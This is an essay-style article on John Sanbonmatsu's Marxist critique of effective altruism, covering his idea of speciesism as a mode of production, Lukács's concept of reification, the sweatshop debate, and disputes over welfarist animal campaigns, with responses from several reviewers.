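# John Sanbonmatsu's critique of effective altruism and longtermism

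## Sanbonmatsu's work and the ideas he starts from

John Sanbonmatsu is an American philosopher at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) in Massachusetts who combines Marxist social criticism with support for animal liberation. By animal liberation he means an end to human domination and killing of other animals, which he thinks only a new form of society can bring about. He also criticizes effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. His main statement on it is a 2023 book chapter, "Effective Altruism and the Reified Mind". Weltman, in a review named after the book, *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, writes that Sanbonmatsu presents effective altruism as enmeshed with capitalism and as a source of reification, the habit of treating living beings as things with fixed and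 measurable properties. Talking to Stallwood in *The Omnivore's Deception by John Sanbonmatsu*, he called the movement "reactionary" and accused it of placing its faith in "capitalist technocracy".

### Career and books

Sanbonmatsu has a doctorate in the History of Consciousness from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and works in critical theory, the tradition of social criticism that began with the Marxists of the Frankfurt School. In a podcast interview, Sentientism's *We've made a civilizational error*, he said critical theorists start from the premise that the world is unfree and ask how people might build a free one.

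His first book, *The Postmodern Prince* (2004), is about the political left's strategy. The title refers to Machiavelli's *The Prince* and to Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who replaced Machiavelli's single ruler with a "modern prince", the revolutionary party. Sanbonmatsu wanted a successor to both, a collective political subject able to challenge capitalism. According to its publisher, Monthly Review, he traced the left's divisions to the New Left of the 1960s, whose stress on self-expression split the movement and created the conditions for postmodernism.

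Sanbonmatsu took the idea of hegemony from Gramsci, and it runs through his later writing on animals. Hegemony is rule that rests on consent, won by shaping what a society takes to be common sense. He explained it in an interview he and Wadiwel published in 2023, *Hegemony, Animal Liberation, and Gramscian Praxis*. He said that white Americans today give no thought to where they stand on slavery, because abolitionists and a civil war removed that choice. On this view, a movement wins when it changes what people regard as open to choice, and laws change afterwards.

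In 1989, well before his book on Gramsci, Sanbonmatsu wrote an article for the leftist journal *Z Magazine* on why the left should take animal rights seriously. He expected an angry response but received no response at all. In 2011 he edited the collection *Critical Theory and Animal Liberation*. The Marxist philosopher Renzo Llorente had first proposed a book on capitalism and animals. When Llorente withdrew, Sanbonmatsu expanded the plan to include feminism, the Frankfurt School and the critique of ideology.

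The collection belongs to critical animal studies, a small academic field that combines radical social criticism with the case for animal liberation. Much of animal ethics is about what moral status an animal has and what individuals therefore owe it. Scholars in critical animal studies also ask how the use of animals reinforces capitalism, male domination and racism, and is reinforced by them. This puts them at odds with animal advocates, whom they criticize for neglecting capitalism, and with socialists, to whom they argue that a classless society could still run slaughterhouses. Sanbonmatsu thinks neither group has paid much attention to these arguments.

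His most recent book, *The Omnivore's Deception: What We Get Wrong about Meat, Animals, and Ourselves*, was published by New York University Press in 2025, though WPI's faculty page still gives an earlier subtitle and the year 2024. It is largely a reply to Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma* (2006), a best-seller that defended eating animals from small, well-run farms. Sanbonmatsu accuses the meat industry of deceiving the public about its violence, and writers like Pollan of telling readers they can eat meat with a clear conscience. He thinks consumers also deceive themselves. The book won him new readers, not all of whom were allies. Hochschartner (2026), in *The Omnivore's Deception and cultivated meat*, admired it despite Sanbonmatsu's past opposition to meat grown from animal cells.

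### The debt to Singer, and the break

Sanbonmatsu came to these ideas through Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to inspire effective altruism. In a college course he read Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", an essay on what the rich owe to poor people far away. Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) then made him a vegetarian. Singer is a utilitarian, which means he judges actions by how far they satisfy or frustrate the interests of everyone they affect. Sanbonmatsu jokingly calls himself "a recovering utilitarian".

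Sanbonmatsu and Singer disagree most sharply over killing animals. In Asinus Novus' *Animal Liberation And Critical Theory. Interview With John Sanbonmatsu* (2013), Sanbonmatsu recalled a conference in Utrecht at which Singer suggested that animals have no strong preference to go on living. If so, killing them painlessly does them little wrong. Sanbonmatsu told Singer afterwards that he had not proved this, and Singer replied that Sanbonmatsu had not proved the opposite.

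Sanbonmatsu points out that trapped animals will gnaw off a limb to escape, which suggests that avoiding pain is not their main aim. But an animal might struggle to get free without having any conception of death, and Singer would want to know whether it has one. Sanbonmatsu's better argument is a retort he thought of too late. He said that Singer's position depends on animals lacking a preference to live, while his own does not. Being wrong about that preference is morally worse for someone who proposes to kill animals than for someone who proposes to refrain.

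### Effective altruism and the 2023 anthology

Effective altruists start from the idea that if a donation would help five people through one charity and only one person through another, and the charities are otherwise alike, there is reason to choose the first. Few people would dispute this, but many donors are less comfortable with what follows from applying it consistently. Gifts to the arts, or to people with whom the donor shares a bond, are usually less effective than the best alternatives. Weltman lists the movement's main areas of work as aid to animals, aid to people alive now, the long-term survival of humanity, and research into how to pursue these aims most effectively. The interest in survival is connected with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.

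The movement grew out of the charity evaluators GiveWell and Giving What We Can, and Animal Charity Evaluators followed in 2012. A 2023 review in the philosophy journal *Mind*, also titled *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, gave estimates of 7,400 active members and $46 billion in pledges.

Critics often describe effective altruism as applied utilitarianism. Alice Crary, in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, traces it to two Oxford philosophers who set out to apply consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Many effective altruists reject the description. In the discussion under Lucchese's *Book Post* (2023), one of them replied that people with many different moral theories can think it important to help others as much as possible. The same commenter denied that the movement cares only about what researchers can easily measure, saying that it relies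 on estimates where no measurement exists. Both replies are fair, within limits, and they matter for reading Sanbonmatsu because an objection to Singer's utilitarianism does not automatically apply to everyone who gives to GiveWell's charities.

His chapter appeared in *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, which Crary edited with Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen for Oxford University Press. All three editors have written on animal ethics, and Adams had contributed to Sanbonmatsu's 2011 collection. The contributors include academic philosophers, community organisers and people who run sanctuaries for farmed animals. Brenda Sanders writes on effective altruism's failure to support community-based activism, Elan Abrell on cultured meat, and Rachel McCrystal on a goat named Fred who freed himself and other animals.

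Weltman counts eleven of the seventeen chapters as concerning animal ethics. Only two chapters and the editors' coda discuss longtermism, and no chapter discusses effective altruism's work for people alive today, such as funding health programmes in poor countries. He remarks that a reader could finish the book believing that nothing is wrong with that work. The *Mind* reviewer agrees that the book's target is the movement's work on animals, but adds that most of the complaints, if they succeed at all, should count equally against its work for humans.

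Weltman also complains that many contributors hardly engage with what effective altruists have written. But he counts Sanbonmatsu's chapter among the six more philosophically substantial ones and recommends it as a clear introduction to its subject, even for students with no interest in effective altruism.

### Speciesism as prejudice and as a system

Sanbonmatsu's quarrel with effective altruism stems from a different idea of what is wrong with the way people treat animals, though both sides call it speciesism. Singer uses the word for a bias in favour of one's own species, comparable to racism or sexism. A person who would never accept "he is of another race" as a reason to ignore someone's pain accepts "it is only a pig" without a second thought. Singer tries to show that the second reason is no better than the first, and hopes that people who see this will change what they eat and what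 they vote for.

Sanbonmatsu thinks that this mistakes a whole way of life for an error in moral reasoning. He calls speciesism a "mode of production", Marx and Engels's term for a long-lasting way of organising material life, such as feudalism or capitalism, that also shapes a society's politics and beliefs. He argues that the use of animals organises human life in this way. People eat animals, work them, wear them and test drugs on them, and also define themselves in contrast to them. In the 2013 interview he summed up the thought behind this arrangement as "We matter because the other beings don't", and said that it gives humans "existential solace".

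Sanbonmatsu acknowledges that this departs from Marx. Marx explained a society mainly by how it organises human labour, and the classes in his theory are groups of people. In Sanbonmatsu's version, the ruling class is humanity as a whole, including exploited workers as well as their employers. Animals are also not simply another kind of worker, because, as he points out, capitalists do not literally eat their employees.

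Speciesism in this sense is far older than capitalism, since people had already held animals as property for thousands of years. Capitalism then drew animals into a system of production that has to keep expanding, and ideas about them changed accordingly. Sanbonmatsu cites Marx's remark that Descartes, who defined animals as machines, saw them with the eyes of the manufacturing period. Biotechnology firms now view them as factories for new commodities. Sanbonmatsu told Wadiwel that speciesism and capitalism have become so entangled that it is almost impossible to separate them even in theory. He still treats them as distinct, because he is sure that overthrowing capitalism would not free animals.

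Sanbonmatsu differs from some of his allies in wanting speciesism to be understood in its own right. The sociologist David Nibert also dates speciesism to well before capitalism, to when humans took up hunting. But according to Wrenn's *Entanglements of Oppression and Liberation*, Nibert treats it as largely a product of whatever economic system is in place. Sanbonmatsu recommends Nibert's work but complains of its "creeping Marxist economism".

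Sanbonmatsu prefers to speak of a system rather than a prejudice because he holds that beliefs about animals express an existing relation of power, so correcting the beliefs leaves the power where it was. He argues this against the writer Melanie Joy, who coined the word "carnism" for the ideology that makes eating meat look natural. Joy compares carnism to patriarchy, which she describes as the ideology behind sexism. Sanbonmatsu replies that patriarchy is a set of actual arrangements, including who does which work and who controls which institutions, and that ideology is "the expression of relations of power, rather than power itself". He notes that Joy's book uses the word "consumer" 51 times and never uses "capitalism".

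He also says that few people seek out films about factory farms, and that many claim they already know where meat comes from when they would rather not know. He calls this "bad faith", Jean-Paul Sartre's term for a self-deception that lets people avoid responsibility for their choices. Because these people are avoiding the information, giving them more of it will not end their self-deception.

This criticism is not quite fair to Singer's definition. Singer was saying what makes the treatment of animals wrong, and one can call racism a prejudice without denying that plantations existed. Sanbonmatsu himself observes that a later chapter of *Animal Liberation* turns from prejudice to "man's dominion", and faults Singer for not explaining how the two connect. The criticism is stronger against a strategy that many advocates have drawn from Singer, which is to keep giving consumers facts and arguments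 until enough of them change their minds.

### What the larger concept explains

A sceptic could accept most of this and still wonder what the phrase "mode of production" adds. Most people believe that animals matter little, most people like meat, and large industries make money by selling it. From these beliefs and interests alone, we would expect leaflets to convert few readers, viewers to avoid slaughterhouse films, and a socialist government to keep its livestock farms.

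In Marx the concept explains more than that, because it includes a mechanism. Owners live off the surplus that workers produce, the two groups have opposed interests, and the workers can bring production to a halt. Sanbonmatsu acknowledges that he has no equivalent, noting that draft horses can't call a general strike. In 2013 he described his remarks on the subject as "only brief, schematic points" and said that he and others in the field had still to work out the contradictions in speciesism that might make it vulnerable. When he discussed weak points with Wadiwel ten years later, he meant contradictions in the capitalist food economy. He also says that capitalism and patriarchy drive the mass killing of animals today. Speciesism, as a separate system, therefore explains little beyond the fact that the killing began before capitalism and might outlast it.

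The two interviews also do not fully agree. In 2023 he described material production as the base and beliefs as resting on it. Each affects the other, he said, but the base has priority. In 2013 he had counted the comfort of feeling superior to animals as part of the mode of production. If that comfort helps sustain the system, then beliefs are among its causes, and Singer was not so wrong to challenge them. Sanbonmatsu's own strategy also suggests this, since he wants intellectuals to expose the ideology of human supremacy and replace society's common sense.

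A plainer claim does seem right, which is that a practice can survive the prejudice that once justified it. Someone who regards mice as the moral equals of dogs will still take medicines that companies tested on mice, and the law will still treat both animals as property. Changing that requires new institutions as well as new opinions. But accepting this doesn't require believing that speciesism is a mode of production, let alone the one on which all the others depend.

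Naydani (2026) raises the same difficulty in her review of Sanbonmatsu's latest book, *Review of The Omnivore's Deception*. She found that his analysis of a whole system fits poorly with his treatment of diet as a personal choice for which individuals bear full responsibility. In 2013 he gave part of an answer when he said that veganism is "the least we can do" for animals, but that going vegan does not in itself change anything for them. The duty therefore does not depend on any strategy for ending the system. Naydani's harder question is about people who cannot easily comply. Sanbonmatsu acknowledges that millions in the global South keep animals because they have few other ways to make a living, but she found no proposal in the book for what they should do instead.

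## Reification and the case against effective altruism's method

Sanbonmatsu thinks effective altruists overlook the system behind the suffering they try to relieve, and he attributes this to the "reified mind" of his chapter's title. The idea goes back to Georg Lukács, a Hungarian Marxist who set it out in his 1923 essay "Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat".

### Lukács's idea

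Lukács started from Marx's account of buying and selling. A coat and a sack of flour have almost nothing in common, but if each sells for $40, people can treat them as equal amounts of the same thing. People create that price through what they make, need and agree to pay, yet it seems to be a property of the coat, like its weight. Under capitalism nearly everything has a price, including people's ability to work.

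An employer who buys work by the hour wants to know what each hour yields, and so divides the job into small operations and times them. A shoemaker who used to make whole shoes now stitches one seam all day. Her skill and her moods matter mainly as sources of error in the schedule. Lukács called such a worker's attitude "contemplative" because she watches a process that seems to run by itself and adjusts to it.

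Lukács thought this attitude spread far beyond the factory. Judges, officials and economists each learn to calculate within their own department and lose sight of how the departments make up one society. People come to treat wages, rents and unemployment like the weather, as something to forecast and prepare for. He called this a "second nature". It doesn't occur to them that they and others keep these arrangements going and could replace them.

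Reification is therefore the mistake of treating a measurement as the whole of a being, or treating an arrangement that people maintain as a fact of nature. Several harmless habits resemble it. A vet who weighs a dog to work out a dose is not taking it for a thing. A bus company has to ignore everything else about its passengers when it counts them. The passengers use the driver to get to work, and can still regard him as a person.

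Lukács wrote about reification in relations between people, and Sanbonmatsu applies the idea to animals as well. In his interview with Wadiwel, he gave an example from conservation. A 2018 report by the World Wildlife Fund and the Zoological Society of London valued nature's "services" to the world economy at up to $125 trillion a year. According to the report, honeybee deaths matter because pollination adds $235–577 billion a year to the value of crops. Sanbonmatsu objected that this leaves no room for the thought that animals have value in themselves. But perhaps the two organizations believed that they do, and chose dollar figures to persuade finance ministers. We can't tell which from the figures alone, and the same is true of a charity evaluator's spreadsheet.

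### The argument of the chapter

Weltman summarises the chapter's claims about capitalism and reification but doesn't quote it. Another reviewer, Dan Boscov-Ellen, a philosopher who contributed to Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*, does quote it. So does Chappell (2023), a defender of effective altruism who dislikes the book, in *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*. Chappell doesn't name Sanbonmatsu, but the page numbers he gives fall within the chapter. The steps connecting the quoted sentences are a reconstruction, based partly on the interview.

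The argument seems to run like this:

1. Capitalism leads people to see society as a collection of separate, given facts.
2. Effective altruists reason in this way. They divide suffering into separate problems, measure each one and look for the cheapest improvement.
3. The problems share a cause in capitalist social relations, which this way of reasoning leaves out of view.
4. The movement depends on people and institutions that benefit from those relations, so its members have a motive not to look.
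5. By directing money and talent, the movement teaches others to reason as it does, and so helps to preserve what causes the suffering.

In the interview, Sanbonmatsu said that the public has a "fragmented and reified view of society" and blamed capitalism for it. His political example was the 2016 US presidential campaign, when liberals told supporters of Bernie Sanders that free college and public health insurance for all were unrealistic. They treated the balance of political forces as something to adapt to, although a strong enough movement might have changed it.

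The chapter makes a similar complaint about the movement's list of priorities. Sanbonmatsu writes that effective altruists wrongly identify the biggest problems as "global health, factory farming, and existential threats", when poor people are in bad health "because of capitalist social relations". (Weltman's remark that no chapter discusses aid to people alive today is therefore a little too strong.)

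Sanbonmatsu argues that the movement is complicit with capitalism. As evidence, he cites its "over-valorization of billionaires and financiers" at the expense of grassroots activists. He also says it "has wound up promoting radical evil", which, according to Chappell, refers to its encouraging people to consider jobs at the US State Department. He attacks William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the movement, for what he calls a "morally repugnant" call for more sweatshops in poor countries. Chappell's interpretations need some care, since he withdrew his criticism of another contributor, Matthew Halteman, after Halteman pointed out that Chappell's quotation left off the words "One might object that".

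Research on effective altruism gives some support to the claim that the movement spreads reification. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare how effective altruists categorize, rank and measure in three areas of their work. They argue that claims to technical and scientific expertise are central to how participants understand philanthropic value, and that these claims help to produce that value. If they are right, a ranking of charities partly shapes what donors regard as valuable. This falls short of reification, because a donor can follow a ranking while knowing what it omits.

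### What a cost per animal leaves out

Suppose a donor has $10,000 to spend on helping pigs. A sanctuary would use it to save one pig from slaughter and care for her for life. A campaign group would use it to win roomier pens for 1,000 farmed pigs. On these invented figures, the sanctuary spends $10,000 per animal helped and the campaign $10, so the campaign looks a thousand times better.

But the comparison counts a rescue and a roomier pen as the same amount of help. Suppose the rescued pig gains ten good years. Each of the 1,000 farm pigs lives for six months, and the extra room adds a tenth of the benefit of a good life over that time. The campaign then produces the equivalent of 50 good years (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1) and the sanctuary ten, so the campaign is still ahead, but by five to one.

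Indirect effects could make up the difference, since people who visit the rescued pig may go on to campaign for others. If the rescue adds a one in a hundred chance of winning the same roomier pens for another 80,000 pigs, it produces a further 40 good years on average, and the two charities do equal good. If it adds only a one in ten thousand chance, the pens would have to go to 8 million pigs for the charities to be equal. Nobody has measured this probability, and the choice between the charities depends on it.

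Effective altruists know about this problem. In the discussion under Lucchese's post, a professional animal advocate quoted MacAskill on the activist Henry Spira's campaign against experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History in New York. The campaign directly helped only about a dozen cats, which made it look like a poor use of effort. But according to Singer it was the first real victory for animal liberation, and it gave the movement momentum. MacAskill worried that effective altruists did not feel allowed to count effects of this kind. Another commenter objected that advocates have made symbolic gestures for years with little clear benefit to farmed animals. The advocate who quoted MacAskill thought measurability bias was the best criticism in the book, but complained that its contributors are too quick to treat the limits of measurement as a reason to fund the projects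 they happen to prefer.

Sanbonmatsu objects to more than bias. The pigs in the roomier pens still go to slaughter, but the calculation doesn't count this against the campaign because it would have happened anyway. He told Wadiwel that animals suffer as a consequence of a prior decision to kill them. The comparison never included a project aimed at that decision, and making the two numbers more precise doesn't correct the omission.

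Refusing to count can also mean rescuing fewer animals. If a second sanctuary offers the same care for $5,000 a pig, a donor who finds the comparison distasteful may rescue one pig when she could have rescued two, and the second pig is as much an individual as the first. Krista Hiddema, another contributor to the book, defends spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in a pig called Esther. At the first sanctuary's price, that money would rescue 60 pigs.

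In his *Mind* review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Pettigrew discusses Singer's decision to pay for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease. Singer said in an interview that this was probably not the best use of his money, which Carol Adams takes as a failure to recognise the claims of care. Pettigrew estimates that five years in a British nursing home costs about £200,000, enough by effective altruists' estimates to prevent the deaths of fifty children. He thinks Singer may have been entitled to spend the money, but that hesitating over such figures is no sign of coldness. In his experience, effective altruists feel the suffering of strangers more than most people do. Because they can't help everyone, they need some way to choose whom to help.

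I think this is a good reply to the claim that measuring denies a being's worth. Sanbonmatsu's best answer is that the donor's budget is itself a "fact" that people have made. Pettigrew concedes part of this when he says that rich people face such choices so often because the world is so unequal. But a donor can know that her $10,000 reflects an unjust distribution of wealth and still have to decide where to send it this year. She would be guilty of reification only if she forgot that injustice while making the decision.

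### Utilitarianism and the sweatshop

MacAskill argued that sweatshop jobs usually pay better than the other work open to people in poor countries, and that boycotts therefore leave the workers worse off. Sanbonmatsu calls this position "merely the artifact of a utilitarian ideology" that cannot recognise exploitation as a problem. Chappell complains that the chapter never engages with MacAskill's reasons. Those reasons don't depend on utilitarianism, since a trade unionist who thinks a factory's owner exploits the workers may still oppose closing the factory.

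Weltman says that several contributors confuse effective altruism with utilitarianism, and he lists philosophical work on the movement that the book never mentions, including an article by Brian Berkey. In another article, *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations*, Berkey (2016) argues that if the world's poor are unjustly disadvantaged, correcting this requires using well-off people's resources to improve poor people's lives. He concludes that the kind of giving effective altruists recommend is at least one appropriate response to injustice.

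Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, defends some of this giving on contractualist grounds. Contractualists ask whether an action can be justified to each person it affects, rather than simply adding up benefits. This defence favours helping the global poor over reducing existential risk, but doesn't show that the movement's poverty programmes are better than every alternative.

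A donor does not have to be impartial either. Pettigrew points out that a large benefit can outweigh a small one even when the donor cares much less about the people who receive it. If she cares twenty times as much about a neighbour as about a stranger, but her money does fifty times as much good abroad, she still has reason to send it abroad.

Pettigrew does think the movement's measurements lean towards utilitarianism. Effective altruists often count quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year in perfect health, and spend much less effort asking people what they want. He notes that GiveDirectly, a charity GiveWell long recommended, is an exception because it gives cash to very poor families and lets them decide how to spend it. But people can reject utilitarianism and still rely on a measure that suits utilitarians best.

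Sanbonmatsu would do better to drop the word "utilitarian" here and rely on the concept of reification. MacAskill compares the sweatshop with the worse jobs around it. A follower of Lukács would ask why those are the only jobs on offer. That is a fair question under any moral theory. But it doesn't show that MacAskill's comparison is wrong, because workers have to live on the jobs that exist while others try to change the economy.

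### Complicity and bad faith

Even if effective altruists learned from the market to compare charities by cost, the method's origin doesn't show that it gives wrong answers. Merchants developed double-entry bookkeeping, and trade unions now use it to manage strike funds.

Sanbonmatsu can reply that origins and funding are still evidence of bias. People rightly look harder at a drug trial when the manufacturer paid for it. Billionaires can choose among many theories of poverty, and few will fund one that blames their own fortunes. Boscov-Ellen draws a similar argument from Crary, who says the movement embraces people who "earn to give", or take highly paid jobs in order to donate more, but doesn't criticize the economy in which they earn the money. This is a good reason to suspect that the movement's comparisons leave out some options, but it gives little reason to doubt the results for the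 options they include, since who buys bed nets doesn't affect whether they prevent malaria.

Sanbonmatsu alleges more than bias when he blames "a pervasive bad faith that impels the reified mind to obscure the truth" about its own complicity. Boscov-Ellen finds this plausible, while admitting that some readers will think it uncharitable. But any disagreement from an effective altruist can then count as a symptom of bad faith. Chappell treats the critics in a similar way. He says the book is just what we should expect if effective altruists were right about everything, since activists who lose out on grants would complain. Both explanations could be given whether or not the people they describe were mistaken.

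Bad faith is also hard to reconcile with reification. Lukács thinks people sincerely mistake capitalism for something natural because it appears that way in daily life, whereas Sartre thinks people in bad faith half know the truth and avoid it. Sanbonmatsu could say that capitalism causes the mistake and that people then hold on to it out of self-interest, but for the second claim he would need evidence about particular people beyond the fact that they live under capitalism.

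### Comparing changes to the system

The book's editors say that effective altruists lack the resources for a fundamental criticism of capitalism. Pettigrew shows why this is doubtful. Effective altruists compare actions by expected value. They list the ways the world might turn out, estimate how good each would be, multiply that value by the outcome's probability given the action, and add up the results. They can evaluate an attempt to change the system the same way.

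For example, suppose $1 million spent on bed nets would prevent 200 deaths. The same sum spent on a political movement might add one chance in 100,000 of a reform that would prevent 50 million deaths. The movement would then prevent 500 deaths in expectation, more than the bed nets. If the added chance is one in a million, the expected number falls to 50, fewer than the bed nets would prevent. These figures are invented too, but they illustrate how heavily the comparison depends on a tiny probability that is very hard to estimate.

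Effective altruists often reply that they are in no position to change the social system. Pettigrew answers that they don't have to be sure of success, and that people who work on humanity's long-term survival already accept very small chances of very large benefits. Revolutions can go badly wrong, but so can a long future. He thinks the evidence allows reformers and revolutionaries to rationally assign different probabilities. He suggests that effective altruists learn from liberation movements, which imagine a wider range of possible societies and sometimes build small versions of them. Communes and off-grid communities provide some evidence of how an alternative might work, but this evidence is limited because they still exist inside the present system.

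Sanbonmatsu has a deeper objection to this kind of calculation, which he explained to Wadiwel with a story. You are in a corridor that leads to three rooms you have visited before, so you seem to have three choices. Then a fire blocks the way you came in, and none of the rooms has a window or another exit. You run past them to the far end and find a second corridor and a stairwell. Someone who estimates the odds before acting will consider only the three rooms. Sanbonmatsu takes from Gramsci the lesson that people discover what is possible only by trying to bring it about.

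This argument has some merit. A strike's chance of success depends on how many workers join, so the odds stay bad if each worker waits for them to improve. But an expected-value calculation can allow for that, because it uses the probability of success given that people act. The story is also persuasive partly because the person in the corridor has nothing to lose. If a donor supports a revolutionary movement instead of buying bed nets, people die whom the nets would have saved.

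Sanbonmatsu answers that the rooms have no exits in the real case either. He predicts that effective altruists will go on seeing progress on poverty and malaria "right up to the moment when the entire system collapses", with billions starving and all animal life destroyed. He introduces this forecast with "no doubt", and Chappell mocks his confidence. Sanbonmatsu could give up the certainty and keep much of his argument, since even a modest chance of such a collapse would be a strong reason to try to prevent it. He would then have to answer the questions an effective altruist would ask about how likely the collapse is and how much a movement could reduce the risk.

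## Effective altruism in the animal movement: reform, liberation and cultured meat

Animal advocates were arguing about reform and revolution long before effective altruists began funding their work. Some practise welfarism (unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name), which means seeking better conditions for the animals people use without first requiring that the use end. Others want the use to stop. Effective altruists have mostly funded meat substitutes and welfarist campaigns, such as those to get hens out of cages. Sanbonmatsu thinks both set back animal liberation.

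### The decision to kill

Welfarists usually describe the problem as factory farming and the wrong as unnecessary suffering. Sanbonmatsu thinks the basic wrong is the decision to kill. He told Wadiwel that people who regard an animal as disposable will inevitably make it suffer. If suffering were the only objection, a farmer who gave animals good lives and quick deaths would be doing nothing wrong. He complained to Stallwood that Singer accepts this, giving a "pass" to "conscientious omnivores". Robinson's *John Sanbonmatsu Thinks You're Lying to Yourself About Food* reports that Sanbonmatsu thinks killing animals for food is indefensible, however humanely farmers do it.

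This is only partly right as a claim about causes. Farmers send both caged and pastured hens to slaughter, yet the two lead very different lives. A circus elephant can suffer for decades though nobody planned to kill her. The moral claim is stronger, because if killing a healthy pig wrongs her, a roomier pen doesn't make up for it. But she still has an interest in being able to turn around before she dies. Opponents of the death penalty often object to conditions on death row too, and few people take this as an endorsement of execution.

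Sanbonmatsu worries mainly about what reformers teach the public. His example is the gestation crate, a metal stall so narrow that a pregnant sow can't turn around in it. Welfarists sponsor laws against the crates when they could demand an end to breeding pigs for slaughter. He says advocates lie whenever they tell people that farming can be made "more humane". In the Sentientism interview he compared "Meatless Mondays" to a promise not to be racist on Wednesdays. His chapter also discusses campaigns for cage-free eggs, according to Wyatt Radzin, a reviewer for Oxford Public Philosophy.

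Sanbonmatsu told Stallwood that he can support a campaign against a particular industry or abuse if it doesn't reinforce the view that animals' lives are worthless. A ban on greyhound racing passes this test, but a "humanely raised" label doesn't. A ban on sow crates is harder to classify, since legislators can pass one without approving of slaughter, and campaigners can argue for one while telling the public that nobody should be killing sows either. So his test seems to rule out a kind of publicity more than a kind of reform. That is a weaker position than the one he took with Wadiwel, when he called welfarism "fundamentally incompatible" with liberation.

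### Whether reforms entrench farming

Supporters argue that these campaigns achieve a lot for the money. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh interviewed Lewis Bollard, who runs farm animal grants at Coefficient Giving, a large funder close to effective altruism. Dwarkesh offered to match $250,000 in donations and told listeners that $1 can help avert ten years of animal suffering. At that rate, the donations and match together would avert five million years. This is a fundraiser's estimate for a group of charities, and cage-free campaigns are only part of their work. Sanbonmatsu would add that all of those animals might still be slaughtered.

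Gary Francione, a legal scholar who wants to abolish all use of animals, also thinks reform has failed. Writing for Oxford Public Philosophy, he argues that because animals are property, the law protects them only as far as protection is economically efficient. He says that after about 200 years of animal welfare laws, people use more animals, in more horrific ways, than ever. Effective altruist funders gave more than $144 million to animal causes while consumption of animal products went up, which one contributor to the anthology takes as proof that the funders are ineffective.

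Chappell replied that consumption might have risen faster without the money, and that cage-free campaigns aim for better lives for hens, not fewer eggs. The first point also applies to Francione's argument. The world's population is about eight times what it was 200 years ago, and people are much richer, so they would probably be eating more meat regardless of cruelty laws.

The best example of a reform doing harm comes from another chapter of the anthology, about India, where some hens still roam freely all their lives. When animal groups recommend cage-free eggs there, they steer well-meaning shoppers towards a factory-farmed egg that is slightly better than the caged kind but far worse than the traditional one. Chappell, who found little else of value in the book, called this chapter by far its most constructive. But the objection applies only where factory farms have not yet taken over,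 because where most hens already live in cages, the campaign has no better ordinary egg to displace.

Reforms could also weaken the industry. Farmers use cages because they are cheap, so a ban raises the price of eggs and people buy somewhat fewer. Sanbonmatsu credits advocates with progress against greyhound racing and the use of elephants in circuses, though he says they have not had "the slightest impact" on the belief that eating animals is natural. If he is right, campaigners made progress against two uses of animals without first changing that belief.

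To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare similar places with and without a ban, and track for years what people there ate and thought. Sanbonmatsu cites no such study in either interview, nor does Chappell in his review. Without one, Sanbonmatsu can reasonably suspect that welfare reforms help sustain animal farming, but he can't treat it as established.

Sanbonmatsu is also wrong if he thinks effective altruists would all be content with kinder farms. *Pathways to victory*, an issue of Coefficient Giving's newsletter, is about how to end animal agriculture altogether. Still, one comment posted with it gives him some support. The commenter complained that the text ignored farms that are "clearly a net positive from a consequentialist point of view", and suggested Joel Salatin's Polyface Farm. Michael Pollan killed chickens there for *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, the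 book Sanbonmatsu has spent years trying to refute. Someone who objects only to suffering will struggle to say what is wrong with the commenter's suggestion.

### Pragmatism and common sense

Welfarists often defend reform as the pragmatic choice. They see a powerful industry and a public that knows little about animal rights, and warn other activists not to alienate people with footage of slaughter. Sanbonmatsu thinks they treat public opinion as fixed. His alternative is the struggle for hegemony, in which a movement tries to change what a society takes to be common sense. He told Wadiwel that Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan understood this better than the left did. Both changed how many voters saw unions, welfare and public ownership, rather than accepting those voters "where they were".

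Sanbonmatsu wants animal advocates to see their movement as offering to lead society, not as a protest. To do this, they would need to get their own intellectuals into journalism and universities and build organizations that work with other movements. At present, he says, most people associate animal rights with the campaign group PETA or with veganism as a lifestyle.

Sanbonmatsu's story of a burning building, in which a woman finds the stairwell only because fire has blocked her way out, is meant to show why pragmatists miss such opportunities. He adds that the revolutionary "conjures" the exit in the act of searching for it, but in the story the stairs already exist. Elsewhere in the interview he accepts that nobody in politics creates from nothing, and a pragmatist can agree with that more modest claim. She should look for opportunities that nobody has noticed, and she may also want to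 reduce immediate harm while she looks.

Sanbonmatsu's own examples of successful hegemony, the end of slavery and votes for women, also involved partial reforms. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and legislated against slavery in most of its empire in 1833. It gave the vote to some women over 30 in 1918 and to women on the same terms as men in 1928. It would be hard to argue that the 1918 law entrenched male rule. According to Hochschartner, Sanbonmatsu discusses the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison and his opposition to incrementalism in his latest book. Garrison may well have been right to demand everything at once, and radicals like him may have made smaller steps easier to win. That would be a reason for a movement to include both radicals and incrementalists.

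### Who gets the money

Sanbonmatsu also objects to the people whom effective altruists support. He told Wadiwel that the "corporate 'welfarist' wing" of the movement and its effective altruist backers are partly to blame for turning animal rights into a cause for white, middle-class vegan shoppers. This loses the movement allies among working people. He added that the class, race and gender of the welfarist wing had stifled grassroots advocacy and silenced many women. That second charge is against the welfarist organizations and applies to effective altruists only as their funders. He cites only the anthology for it.

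The anthology does contain some evidence. Brenda Sanders and the sanctuary founder Kathy Stevens both describe effective altruists devaluing their work and endangering its funding. Weltman writes that Carol Adams's chapter details specific harm done by sexual harassers in the effective altruist community. Francione agrees that sexism in the animal movement is shocking, but says he was already criticizing PETA's campaigns for it in 1989 or 1990, long before effective altruism existed. Effective altruists therefore didn't create the problem, but they are responsible for which organizations they funded once it was known.

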